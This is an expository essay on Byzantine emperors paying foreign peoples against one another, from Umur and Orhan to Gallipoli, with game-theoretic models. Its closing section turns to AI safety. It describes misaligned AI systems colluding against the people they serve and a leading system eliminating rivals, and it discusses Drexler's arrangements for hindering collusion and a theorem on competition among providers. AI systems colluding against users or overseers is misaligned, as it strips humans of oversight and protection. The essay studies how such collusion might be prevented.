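Kantakouzenos turned to Umur, emir of Aydin on the Aegean coast, whom he had known for years. In the winter of 1342–43 Umur sailed up the river Maritsa and relieved Didymoteichon, where Bulgarians were besieging Kantakouzenos's wife. The cold drove him home, but he returned in the spring and stayed for about a year, then came again in 1345. Shukurov thinks only Umur's help saved Kantakouzenos from a crushing defeat. The regency tried to bribe Umur to abandon him, but failed.

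Umur's men took much of their reward from the people they were helping Kantakouzenos to rule. The fifteenth-century historian Doukas, in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* (English translation, 1975), describes them plundering the country from Gallipoli to Selymbria and going home with many captives. Kantakouzenos knew to expect this from a campaign against Albanian rebels in 1336, when the Byzantines refused to enslave fellow Christians but could not stop their Turkish allies from doing so. Andronikos III bought some of those captives back.

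Umur went home because he had an emirate to defend. After crusaders seized the harbour of Smyrna in 1344, he could spare less and less time for Thrace. He died in 1348 attacking the crusaders' fortress at Smyrna.

The Turks hired by the regency were less useful. Troops it hired in 1343 retreated when they heard that Umur was coming. Later it hired men from the emirate of Saruhan, who plundered Bulgarian and Byzantine territory and then marched on Constantinople to demand their wages. When they were not paid, they ravaged the land as far as Selymbria. Kantakouzenos eventually won them over with help from Aydin and sent them home.

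### Orhan and Gallipoli

Both sides also sought help from Orhan, the Ottoman emir, who ruled the Anatolian shore nearest the capital. Under a treaty of 1333, Andronikos III had paid him 12,000 hyperpyra a year to leave Nikomedeia and nearby towns alone, and had collected the money from the people who lived there. (The hyperpyron was the gold coin that had replaced the nomisma.) Orhan still took Nikomedeia in 1338.

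Orhan chose Kantakouzenos over the regency in the winter of 1344–45, and in the summer of 1346 he married Kantakouzenos's daughter Theodora. Constantine VII had written his son a speech for refusing this kind of marriage request. *Orhan Bey's Marriage with Byzantine Emperor Kantakuzeneos' Daugther Theodora* notes that the marriage was meant to secure military help but also put the two sides on a more equal footing. Theodora remained a Christian. Doukas writes that Orhan sent 10,000 men into Thrace that year, and that they sold many Byzantines into slavery.

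In February 1347 supporters inside Constantinople let Kantakouzenos in with 1,000 men, and he became senior emperor over John V, who married his daughter. He had won the throne through his Turkish alliance, but thousands of Turkish soldiers had learned their way around Thrace in the process. In his own history, Kantakouzenos describes nearly 2,000 Turkish horsemen crossing the Hellespont to plunder in 1348, when he had just dismissed most of his army. He beat them with his remaining men and surrounded the survivors on a hill. They recognised him from the civil war and surrendered. Another son-in-law, Nikephoros, attacked them during the talks, and Kantakouzenos shouted to the Turks in their own language to run back up the hill. Then he gave them presents and sent them home. He wrote the history in his own defence, but the story does him little credit as a ruler, because he rewarded men who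 had just raided his empire.

In 1352 John V went to war with Kantakouzenos's family, with Serbian, Bulgarian and Venetian support. Kantakouzenos sent for 10,000 Ottoman troops, who won a battle on the Maritsa late that year, according to EBSCO. Ottoman soldiers also acquired a base at Tzympe, near Gallipoli. Vasiliev writes that the stronghold fell into Turkish hands, but Shukurov writes that Kantakouzenos himself had settled about 500 Turkish soldiers there with their families and given them tax income in return for service. Orhan's son Süleyman then crossed over and declared the district "his own colony and his father's land".

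Kantakouzenos offered 10,000 hyperpyra for Tzympe but failed to get it back. In March 1354 an earthquake wrecked the towns of southern Thrace. The Turks at Tzympe moved into the ruins, and Orhan's son Süleyman occupied Gallipoli, which controlled the crossing from Asia. Orhan said Süleyman had acted on his own, but offered to settle the matter for 40,000 hyperpyra. Kantakouzenos went to Nikomedeia to conclude the deal and waited there until Orhan sent word that he was ill.

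Even if the hyperpyron had been as good as the old solidus, 40,000 of them would have held only about 556 pounds of gold. Gallipoli was worth far more than that to the Ottomans, who could now bring men into Europe whenever they liked. Kantakouzenos could not threaten to cut them off from Asia, because he had no fleet. In 1348 the Genoese, who had a colony across the harbour from Constantinople, burned nearly all the galleys he was building. The citizens paid for new ones, but on the day of the battle with the Genoese a sudden wind capsized three and swept the crews off the rest. In November 1354 John V returned to the capital, the crowd rose in his favour, and Kantakouzenos soon gave up the throne.

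### What else had gone wrong

Turks were already coming to the empire before rival claimants hired them. A band of 200 had ambushed Alexios near Nikomedeia in about 1073, four years before Botaneiates rebelled. From 1321 raiders from Anatolia plundered the lands of every party in Thrace, and horsemen from the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on the steppe, also came from the north. By 1341 Kantakouzenos was calling Thrace a "Scythian wilderness". The claimants gave some of these soldiers towns and a reason to stay in them.

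The empire had also become much weaker, as the table shows. The tenth-century figures come from Theotokis and Leo the Deacon, and those for 1081 from Anna Komnene. The limit on later armies comes from the online article *Palaiologan army*, and the other late figures from Shukurov and Kantakouzenos.

| | Tenth century | 1081 | 1330s–1350s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field army | Usually under 10,000, with up to 30,000 for special campaigns | About 300 men and a few foreign troops at the start of the reign | Never more than 5,000 |
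| Ships | Over 300 sent to the Danube in 971 | A fleet, and small boats for night raids | Three in a battle of 1337; most new galleys burned in 1348 |
| Gold for a foreign ruler | 108,000 solidi to Sviatoslav | 360,000 coins promised to the German king | 12,000 hyperpyra a year to Orhan; 40,000 discussed in 1354 |

Alexios promised the German king coins amounting to 5,000 pounds at the old standard to attack Guiscard. He agreed to send 144,000 of them at once, in an older and purer issue, and the rest after the king had sworn an oath. Either the treasury was less empty than Alexios's daughter believed, or he could still raise a great deal of money quickly. Kantakouzenos, by contrast, had to ask the merchants of Constantinople to pay for his galleys.

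Most of this decline had causes other than hired Turks. Qalam blames eleventh-century governments for cutting the army and then paying their mercenaries late, which led the mercenaries to mutiny. The crusaders' conquest of 1204 split the empire into small states that fought one another. With Anatolia, the empire lost farmland that had provided taxes and soldiers, and the raids on Thrace ruined much of the farmland that remained. Plague reached Constantinople in 1347, too late to explain the civil war, but it must have made recovery harder.

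FHW, a Greek foundation's history site, describes the Turkish conquest of Thrace as an ultimate consequence of the civil war of 1341–1347. This seems fair if it means the war made the conquest quicker and easier. Orhan already held the opposite shore and had tried to land near Constantinople in 1337, so he might eventually have crossed without an invitation. But Andronikos III and Kantakouzenos had used three ships and seventy horsemen to repel that attempt. By 1354 both sides in the civil war had spent years helping Turkish armies enter Thrace, and neither could drive them out.

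After that, emperors had little land or money left to offer. Turks in the Balkans could gain more under the Ottomans, and those who still fought in Byzantine civil wars usually came because the Ottoman ruler sent them. When Andronikos took the throne from his father, John V, in 1376 with Genoese help, John needed Ottoman support to win it back three years later.

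## What made the policy work and what made it fail

In 551 Justinian cleared raiders out of the Balkans by sending money to a people who lived beyond the Don. Eight centuries later Kantakouzenos could not buy back a single fort from soldiers he had invited into the empire. The empire was far poorer by then, but poverty can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also failed for Nikephoros II, who had 1,500 pounds of gold to spare when he hired Sviatoslav and was winning his other war.

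### Was there a policy?

Historians disagree about whether the emperors were following a policy at all. The military strategist Edward Luttwak makes the boldest case that they were. In *The Grand Strategy of the Byzantine Empire* (2009), he asks why the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by so long when its enemies were more dangerous and it had less room to retreat. The Alps and the Pyrenees shielded much of the west, while most of the eastern provinces lay close to a threatened frontier.

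Luttwak argues that eastern emperors relied less on force than earlier Romans had, and more on persuasion. They recruited allies, talked enemies out of attacking, and got potential enemies to attack one another. When they fought, they tried to contain an enemy without destroying him, since he might be useful against the next one. Luttwak finds this approach in the fifth century, when Attila turned west, and again in 1282, when Charles of Anjou was about to invade the empire from Italy but lost Sicily to a revolt that the emperor Michael VIII had helped to organise.

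Luttwak thinks gold worked only with an army behind it, because bribes from a weak emperor just made the recipients want more. In his view, the army was paid for by a tax system that no enemy could match. The list of his principles in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, includes watching the enemy constantly, preferring skirmishes to all-out attacks, and treating subversion as the best path to victory.

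The historian Dimitri Obolensky had earlier argued for a coherent diplomacy of another kind, which he called "defensive imperialism". In his account the emperors wanted security more than territory, and sought it by drawing their neighbours into a "commonwealth" of Christian peoples who recognised the emperor's supremacy without being his subjects. On this view, payments, titles, brides and missionaries were parts of one effort. The theory fits the Rus well, since Vladimir's baptism and marriage did more for the empire's safety than any payment to his father, Sviatoslav. It fits the steppe peoples less well, since Boultzous went on raiding after his baptism and the Pechenegs rebelled within about two years of theirs.

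The Byzantinist Anthony Kaldellis reviewed Luttwak's *The Grand Strategy of the Byzantine Empire* for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* in 2010 and found its history weak. He accepts that the Byzantines preferred persuasion to decisive battles. But he objects that the strategy Luttwak describes hardly changes over many centuries and doesn't account for commanders who preferred war and won, such as Nikephoros II and John I. He also doubts that the strategy began with Attila. Emperors had already been handling the Goths in much the same way for a century, and Luttwak himself writes that Augustus and his successors bought enemies off when that was cheaper than fighting.

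Kaldellis also doesn't think Attila was unbeatable. When Attila attacked the east in 441, Theodosius II had sent many units away to fight the Vandals, and western armies beat Attila in 451. Theodosius paid him because it cost less than fighting, a decision that didn't require a grand strategy.

Kaldellis considers the neglect of civil war a more serious omission. The Byzantines fought civil wars about as often as foreign ones, so they designed their armies and commands to guard against rebels as well as invaders. This fits the cases closely. Justin II refused to pay the Avars partly to please people who had resented Justinian's taxes. John I let Sviatoslav go on generous terms while a rival's family was plotting against him in the capital. A historian who looks only at the frontier will mistake decisions an emperor made to keep his throne for foreign strategy.

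Theotokis thinks emperors had no clear concept of grand strategy and calls what they did "crisis management on a grand scale". But he also thinks the empire's position between two continents, its shortage of men and money, and its dislike of risky battles pushed them towards similar choices.

The cases are probably best treated as separate bargains, made by rulers with similar tools and similar problems. The tools changed little. In 1091 Alexios took an oath and hostages from the Cumans, much as Constantine VII had recommended doing with the Pechenegs. But Constantine also tried to pass on a plan, and less than twenty years after he did, Nikephoros hired one of the peoples it was meant to restrain.

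### Splitting rivals with rewards

Political scientists use the term "wedge strategy" for an attempt to break up a hostile alliance or stop one from forming. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects use selective accommodation, meaning concessions and other inducements to some potential enemies and not others. A state on the defensive can neutralise a lesser threat this way and concentrate on the main one. Tiberius II, Phocas and Heraclius all did this when they paid the Avars in order to free troops for the war with Persia.

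*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee 2022) summarises a panel at the American research organisation CNA where Crawford listed questions for a state that wants to divide its rivals. Several of these questions fit the Byzantine cases well.

A divider can try to win a rival over or merely keep it neutral, and Crawford advises that the smaller aim is sometimes more rewarding. In 944 Romanos wanted Igor to go home, and a payment achieved this. Nikephoros wanted Igor's son Sviatoslav to fight a war for him, but Sviatoslav kept what he conquered.

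Crawford also asks whether the divider can offer more than its adversary of whatever the group it is courting wants most. Byzantium's inability to do so explains several of its failures better than a shortage of gold does. Gold worked best on people who already had somewhere to live, but the Avars of the 560s needed land, which they could get through Alboin's war but not from the emperor. The Pechenegs of 1046–47 also needed land.

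Crawford also worries that a divider's allies may not share its main enemy. Tiberius lost the Turks as allies this way when he paid the Avars.

A CNA study covered six recent Chinese and Russian attempts to pull countries away from the United States. The only clear success was Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. The Byzantine record is not unusually poor by comparison, though six cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. CNA also concluded that rewards generally work better than pressure, which can drive the target closer to its allies.

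Izumikawa points out that history has many exceptions to the rule about rewards. In his theory, states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they face a grave threat and have too little to offer. Justinian combined the two when he threatened to give Sandilch's pay to the Kutrigurs if Sandilch did not fight them. Agathias reports that the threat worked, but Justinian could make it only because he had been paying Sandilch for years.

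### Why rivals fail to combine

The steppe peoples might have done better by refusing to fight one another and sharing the empire's wealth. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule 2009) uses two standard games to explain why people in this position often fail to cooperate, and how an outsider who would lose from their cooperation can prevent it.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a share of the stag is worth G and a hare H, joining the hunt makes sense only if the chance that the other hunter turns up is greater than H/G. Two rulers considering a joint attack on Constantinople face a similar choice. An emperor can pay one of them to stay at home, which raises H, or he can make each doubt that the other will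 come.

Posner and colleagues discuss three tools, which are sabotaging communications, bribes and penalties. A fleet could have the same effect as sabotage, as in 626, when Byzantine ships kept the Persians from joining the Avars.

The other game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. In each round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better over time if neither cheats. Cooperation can last if both players care enough about future rounds. The Utigurs and the Kutrigurs would both have gained by leaving each other alone and collecting their presents. Justinian increased the reward for cheating by offering each people's money to the other.

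Neither game explains where the distrust comes from. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, describes a model by Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror who sets his subjects against each other gets a larger share of a smaller total. In the model, the loss from the smaller total always outweighs the gain from the larger share, so he would rather rule a united people and should stir up conflict only where divisions already exist.

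The first of these results doesn't apply to the steppe, because the emperor collected no taxes there and a war that ruined two peoples cost him little beyond his presents. The point about existing divisions does apply. Alexios spent years trying to split the Pechenegs and, according to his daughter, won over nobody. The Cumans had fought the Pechenegs over loot in 1087, before Alexios offered them anything, and four years later they helped him destroy the Pechenegs.

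### An illustration: payment or attack

Some simple arithmetic shows when a ruler would rather take the emperor's money than attack. Suppose that he receives S solidi a year and values each payment at a fraction d of the one before, because he may die or the emperor may stop paying. If the payments have no fixed end, they are worth S + dS + d²S and so on, which adds up to S/(1 − d). An attack has a chance p of capturing wealth W, of which he would keep a share k, and it costs him C. He prefers the payment as long as

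S/(1 − d) > p × k × W − C

Let S be 100,000 solidi, the sum Maurice agreed to pay the Avars in 585. The other figures are invented: d is 0.9, W is 10 million, k is a half and C is zero. The payments are then worth 1 million solidi to him.

| Chance of success | Value of attacking | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500,000 | Takes the payment |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | Has no preference |
| 0.3 | 1,500,000 | Attacks |

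To keep the peace when the chance is 0.3, the emperor would have to pay more than 150,000 a year or make an attack cost more than 500,000.

A share of one half implies that the ruler has a partner. If he attacked alone, he might keep all 10 million but have only one chance in twenty of getting it. The attack would then be worth 500,000, and he would again prefer the payment. So an emperor who could break up the partnership would not have to pay more.

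The inequality assumes that a ruler who attacks and fails gets nothing afterwards, but emperors often paid such rulers anyway. Zabergan lost outside Constantinople in 559 and still went home with the promise of an annual payment. If a ruler keeps receiving his 100,000 a year after a failed attack, an attack with a 0.1 chance of success is worth 500,000 plus nine-tenths of the 1 million he would get by keeping the peace, or 1.4 million in total. If he loses nothing by attacking, he should attack however small his chance of success. To deter him, the emperor must either stop paying after a failed attack, as Heraclius did in 626, or have an army that can inflict heavy losses on him.

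Payments could also make a later attack more likely to succeed. The Avar khagan, for example, used some of the Byzantine gold and silk to hold together the peoples who fought for him.

### The cases compared

The seven cases suggest eight conditions that might have made the policy work:

1. There are several rivals, and none of them can absorb the others.
2. The payer has wealth that the rivals want but cannot seize, behind walls and a fleet.
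3. The payer can go on paying every year.
4. The payer knows more about the rivals than they know about each other.
5. The payer has an army that can punish a broken promise and repair a mistake.
6. Distance or a choke point keeps the rivals from attacking easily.
7. The paying side is united.
8. The balance of power changes slowly enough for the payer to adjust.

The table divides two of the cases, because the results within them were so different.

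| Bargain | What helped the emperor | What he lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utigurs against Kutrigurs, 551–560 | Two fairly equal peoples, one of them far away | Enough troops on the Danube | The two peoples wore each other out |
| Avars, 558–626 | Walls, a fleet and a large revenue | Neighbours who could resist the Avars, and knowledge of what they needed | One strong neighbour, who besieged the capital |
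| Turks against Persia, 568–579 | A shared enemy | Quick communication, and agreement about the Avars | The Turks attacked Byzantine cities |
| Turks against Persia, 626–628 | A shared enemy, and armies close together | Much of his revenue | Persia gave back the lost provinces |
| Magyars and Pechenegs against Bulgaria, 894–917 | Ships on the Danube | Commanders who cooperated, and an enemy who could not hire allies too | Symeon won both wars |
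| Rus against Bulgaria, 967–972 | A strong army and fleet | An ally who would go home | John had to drive the Rus out |
| Pechenegs, 1045–1053 | Two leaders who hated each other | Distance, and an army that could win | The Pechenegs settled inside the empire |
| Cumans against Pechenegs, 1091 | An existing quarrel | A strong army of his own | The Pechenegs ceased to be a threat |
| Turks in the civil wars, 1078–1354 | Rival emirates, in the later wars | Unity, and in the end money, ships and soldiers | Much of Anatolia was lost, then Gallipoli |

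Nine bargains are a small sample, and whether each one counts as a success depends on the date chosen for judging it. Hiring the Avars looked clever in 560 but disastrous in 626. People also study Byzantine diplomacy because the empire lasted, which makes whatever its emperors did look wise. The western emperors and their subjects paid too. In 409 the Roman senate gave the Gothic king Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold, along with silver, silk and pepper, to lift his blockade of Rome (Guest 2008, *Roman Gold and Hun Kings*), but his men sacked the city the next year.

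The evidence is also thin. Most of what historians know about payments to the Huns comes from Priscus, who went on the embassy to Attila and whose history survives only in fragments. Guest quotes an earlier scholar who said that without these fragments "we would be lost". The years when payments worked are probably the worst recorded.

The nine cases can show that a condition was unnecessary, if a bargain succeeded without it, but they can't prove that one was necessary. In three of them, the emperor got most of what he wanted and didn't soon face a stronger enemy he had helped create: the first war between the Utigurs and the Kutrigurs in 551, the Turkish alliance of 626–628, and the hiring of the Cumans in 1091. Even these are open to argument, since Ricci holds that the Utigurs' feud with the Kutrigurs prepared the way for the Avars.

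### What the successes had in common

In all three successes, the people the emperor had hired went home. The Utigurs returned across the Don with their captives, most of the Turks left before the decisive battle with Persia, and the Cumans went back to the steppe. The policy failed with the Avars, Sviatoslav and Sulayman, who all tried to stay.

The policy needed rivals who could not absorb one another, in the sense that the winner could not add the loser's strength to his own. The Cumans destroyed the Pechenegs as an independent people, but they took over neither the Pechenegs' land nor their warriors, and Alexios recruited many of the survivors himself. Bayan, by contrast, repeatedly added the strength of those he defeated to his own, and Sviatoslav was beginning to do the same when he took Bulgarians into his army.

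Geography made this condition hard to meet on the Danube. Theotokis argues that Bulgaria could never be a reliable ally, because if it was strong enough to hold the river against the steppe, it could also threaten Constantinople, and if it was weak, Bulgaria and Constantinople were both in danger. John I annexed eastern Bulgaria and restored the forts along the river, but the empire then bordered the Pechenegs.

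The emperor's main store of wealth was also out of reach in all three successes. Constantinople's walls and fleet mattered most when a bargain had already failed, as in 626. Rome, which had also paid its attackers but lacked such protection, was sacked in 410. Constantinople's walls did not protect the rest of the empire, however, and were no help once Melissenos had let Turkish garrisons into the towns of western Anatolia.

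Finally, in all the successes, no other Byzantine was bidding for the same allies. Byzantines rebelled often and the empire survived many coups, so success did not require complete unity. The damage was greatest when rival claimants to the throne hired foreigners against each other, because each would give away what belonged to the whole empire in order to win.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) gives a formula for how disunity affects a side's chance of winning. It models a conflict as a series of battles between two sides, each of which may be split into parts that fight separately. Park and Tegmark devised the model for people whose livelihoods AI threatens, and they also apply it to the Napoleonic Wars. If the enemy is twice as strong in total and split in two, the formula gives a united defender a one-in-three chance of winning and a defender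 split in two a one-in-five chance. They prove that complete unity gives the defender the best chance against a strong enough enemy.

By the same formula, the united defender in this example has a one in three chance of winning whether the enemy is united or split in two. Splitting the enemy makes each battle easier, but the defender has to win more of them. The emperor gained more from keeping two neighbours at war than from keeping them apart, whereas in this model the enemy's parts never fight each other.

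The policy was harder to carry out when foreign rivals courted the same allies, but it could still work. Symeon had been making offers to the Pechenegs before they went home in 917, and Igor hired Pechenegs in 944. In 1091 the Pechenegs were secretly negotiating with the Cumans, but Alexios still won the Cumans over.

### What helped, and when

Some bargains did not require an army. Justinian got rid of Chinialon without a battle, as far as Procopius tells us, and Alexios was short of men when the Cumans arrived. But over several centuries some bargains were bound to go wrong, and then the emperor needed soldiers or a great deal of luck. John I had an army that could expel Sviatoslav, while Kantakouzenos had no similar force to use at Gallipoli.

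Force could also make a later reward more effective. In Lee's summary, the CNA analyst Andrew Taffer says that the United States divided China from the Soviet Union by applying pressure first and offering rewards later. Similarly, John offered the Rus grain and trading rights at Dorostolon only after he had trapped them, so in Luttwak's terms he was not paying from weakness. By contrast, most increases in the payments to the Avars followed an Avar success or a crisis in the war with Persia.

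The empire needed a steady income to buy peace, but not to hire an ally for one campaign. Guest explains that in the fourth and fifth centuries the mines produced only a fraction of the gold the emperors gave away, so the mint struck most new solidi from coins collected as taxes. Gold that went to the Huns left this cycle unless they spent it in the empire, but the land tax brought in more every year. Peter of Bulgaria kept the peace for almost forty years while Constantinople paid him. Heraclius had lost much of his revenue, but he attracted the Turks with a shared enemy and an offer of his daughter in marriage.

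A regular payment also gave the recipient something to renegotiate. In 434 Attila and his brother got 700 pounds of gold a year, twice the earlier figure, and the treaty of 447 tripled that amount. To protect its dignity, the government made Attila a Roman general and disguised the gold as a general's supplies. This let the court present the payment as a salary at home, but it didn't deceive Attila or limit what he could demand. When he discovered that the Romans had plotted to kill him, he called Theodosius II his slave, bound to pay him tribute.

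Better information helped most when the emperor was choosing whom to hire. In 558 Justinian did not know why the Avars had come west, and that gap in his knowledge probably did more harm than any other. But the Byzantines' advantage in information was smaller than Luttwak suggests. He quotes Turxanthus's complaint about the route through the Caucasus to show how the emperors could manipulate less informed foreigners, but Turxanthus had seen through that trick, and Symeon was not easy to fool either.

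In 1091 a little well-timed information was enough, since Alexios needed to know only how things stood between the Cumans and the Pechenegs.

Distance protected the empire but made it harder to fight alongside its allies. It kept the Utigurs out of Thrace, but it also kept Justin II and the Turks from coordinating their attacks on Persia. Heraclius avoided this problem by meeting the Turks in the Caucasus. The most useful ally lived far from Constantinople and could still fight where the emperor needed him. The Dnieper rapids slowed the Rus, but the Danube stopped being a barrier when it froze, as it did before Zabergan's raid and again before Tyrach's crossing.

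An emperor could succeed once even when the balance of power was changing fast, as Heraclius and Alexios did when they struck bargains in the middle of a crisis. Slow change mattered much more if he wanted an arrangement to last. Theotokis notes that Byzantine diplomacy depended on watching the northern peoples closely and responding quickly when power shifted among them. Emperors could do this during the long, quiet Khazar period.

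It was much harder with the Avars, who went from asking for presents to ruling the Carpathian Basin in ten years. In the illustration, a payment that keeps the peace when an attack has a 0.1 chance of success no longer does so when the chance is 0.3, and an emperor who learns of the change a year late has already paid for part of the attack. Even a good description of the steppe went out of date quickly. In about 950, Constantine VII listed the peoples who could threaten the Khazars but did not include the Rus, whose prince Sviatoslav wrecked the Khazar state in 965.

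## The argument over setting rival AI systems against each other

Emperors had to deal with whichever peoples arrived on the steppe. AI developers can choose how many systems to build, what to train each one on and which ones can communicate, so they might be better placed to keep rivals apart. People who study misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject) disagree sharply about whether this would help. Their main worry is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve.

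### Why several systems might be safer than one

The hopeful argument is that AI systems misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with one another too. If two developers each fail to give a system the goals they wanted, there is no obvious reason for the two systems to end up with the same goals. Neither system would then be loyal to the other, and humans could reward whichever one exposed its rival.

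In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child might manage by getting the candidates to evaluate and criticise each other. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses a more ambitious version from the Foresight Institute, which hopes that a variety of AI systems would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post also raises the worry that the systems might respect such checks among themselves and still act as an unchecked government towards humans.

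The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligent systems would probably be safer than one. Suppose each system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then be hostile or indifferent nine times out of ten, but in a large population about a tenth would be on humanity's side. Humans might also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. But if the systems fought for long, humans could become civilian casualties. Such a war would probably be more like Umur's fighting in Thrace, where his soldiers plundered the inhabitants, than the war between the Utigurs and Kutrigurs, who fought beyond the Danube.

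Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether there would be several rivals for long. In their model, one system starts L days before another and needs A days to prepare an attack, while the other needs D days to prepare a defence. The first system wins outright if A is less than L + D. In an example with purely illustrative figures, the lead is 60 days, the attack takes six days to prepare and the defence takes three. The first system could then eliminate its rival within a week, before the rival had even started. Bayan, by comparison, took about ten years to absorb or drive out the empire's other neighbours on the Danube.

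### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that humans could prevent collusion. He considers question-answering systems that no one fully trusts, some of which might be superintelligent. Drexler thinks that whether these systems collude depends on how people arrange them, though many researchers assume that they inevitably would. He also thinks that engineers would want most of the arrangements that hinder collusion for other reasons.

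| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How a designer could arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several for competing answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it | Let any critic expose a false answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Train some to propose and others to find fault |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange information |
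| Repeated dealings in the open | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier questions |
| All of them know the situation | They know little about it in common | Train each only on what its task requires |

A single defector can expose a secret that all the others keep. If each of 20 hypothetical systems is 95 per cent likely to keep a secret, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. In the 440s one informer ruined Theodosius II's plot among the Akatziri.

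The argument is weakest in assuming that the systems would act independently. Twenty copies of one model would tend to make the same decision, so the chance would be close to 95 per cent again. Copies with the same goal might also have no reason to compete, since any one copy's success may achieve it for all of them. Drexler accepts that for some purposes humans would have to treat any number of copies as one source. Critics added that developers train most large models on much the same text, and that models deployed on the internet would be hard to isolate from one another. One critic pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, which suggests that larger groups aren't always safer.

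Drexler's general reply is that he needs only at least one arrangement that works, so showing that others would fail doesn't refute him. The logic is fair, but a developer still has to know whether the arrangement it has built is one that works.

### A theorem about competition

Drexler also said that anyone dismissing such a promising approach needs something like a theorem. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem on the hopeful side. It proves that when a user takes advice from several AI providers, none of which shares her interests, competition can still give her nearly the result she would get from one perfectly aligned model.

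The main condition concerns the providers' interests taken together. Let u(a, y) be the user's score, between 0 and 1, when she takes action a and the true state of the world is y. Let U₁(a, y), U₂(a, y) and so on be the providers' scores for the same outcome. Collina and colleagues call the market approximately aligned if there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

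|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted mix of the providers' interests always comes within ε of the user's. They give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has only one maker, the biases cancel in the average, provided that all the relevant companies take part.

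Each provider first fixes how its model will converse, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user learns how the models behave, questions them as well as she can, and acts. The theorem covers Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model. In every such equilibrium, the user's expected score is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. This holds if such a model could teach her the best action, or if she tests all the models and then uses only the best one.

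The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the model a perfectly aligned provider would release. The user would then do at least as well as with an aligned model, whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their scores doesn't rise either. That average follows the user's own score to within ε, so the switch can't raise her score by more than 2ε. She therefore already does almost as well without the switch as she would with an aligned model.

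### The judge and the two lawyers

Collina and colleagues use a criminal trial to illustrate the role of competition. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge doesn't know which, but the prosecutor and the defence lawyer do. The table gives everyone's score for each outcome.

| Outcome | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts an innocent one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
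| Acquits a guilty one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits an innocent one | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's score is always the sum of the lawyers' scores, so the condition holds exactly and ε is zero. (Halving her scores would make the weights add up to 1 without changing what she wants.)

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge will convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", the odds are even, so she acquits. Out of 300 defendants, she convicts 100 guilty ones and acquits the other 100 guilty ones and all 100 innocent ones. Her average score is 5/3, compared with 2 if she got every verdict right.

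This can't last once the lawyers take each other into account. The prosecutor averages 2/3 and could get 4/3 by telling the judge the truth. A slanted report might earn him even more, but it would give the defence lawyer a reason to reveal more. By the theorem, a pair of reports is stable only if the judge averages 2.

The equilibrium test covers only one provider changing its model at a time, so the theorem doesn't apply to lawyers who agree on a story together. In this example no such agreement could benefit both lawyers, because everyone cares only about the verdict, and the lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, which is already as high as it can go. But if the lawyers could take over the court and share its budget, both might prefer that to any verdict, and the judge's interests would no longer be a mix of theirs. The condition therefore excludes the situation that makes people worry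 about collusion, in which all the systems want something at the user's expense.

Providers' interests can also line up against users without any agreement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how this could happen when a platform both ranks products and controls the AI agents that shop there for consumers. Making the agents follow their instructions more faithfully only modestly reduced the harm to consumers.

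### How often the condition would hold

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having 100 versions of a model, each with differently worded instructions, judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mix had about half the squared error of the best single version. With film ratings, where the target scores came from real people, the error fell by more than 70 per cent. The weights mattered, since a plain average of the versions' film ratings did worse than the best single version. These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the condition limits the worst error over every action and state.

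The condition could also hold because developers all aim to serve the user's interests but make different errors. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of models will satisfy it. With ten possible actions, ten states and an ε of 0.1, the formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives 415 as the number of models needed to be 95 per cent sure that the condition holds. Fewer might be enough, but there are nowhere near 415 independent developers of leading models. Errors that all the developers share wouldn't average out.

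A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the model to users who want different things. A similar condition still protects everyone if providers can tailor a model to each user, but the protection can fail completely if each provider has to offer the same model to all. In one version of the paper's example, a provider scores 1/4 if the first user finds the right answer and 3/4 if the second gives up and takes a safe option. A rival provider has the opposite preferences about the two users. Any model that helps one user also helps the other, so both providers do best by revealing nothing.

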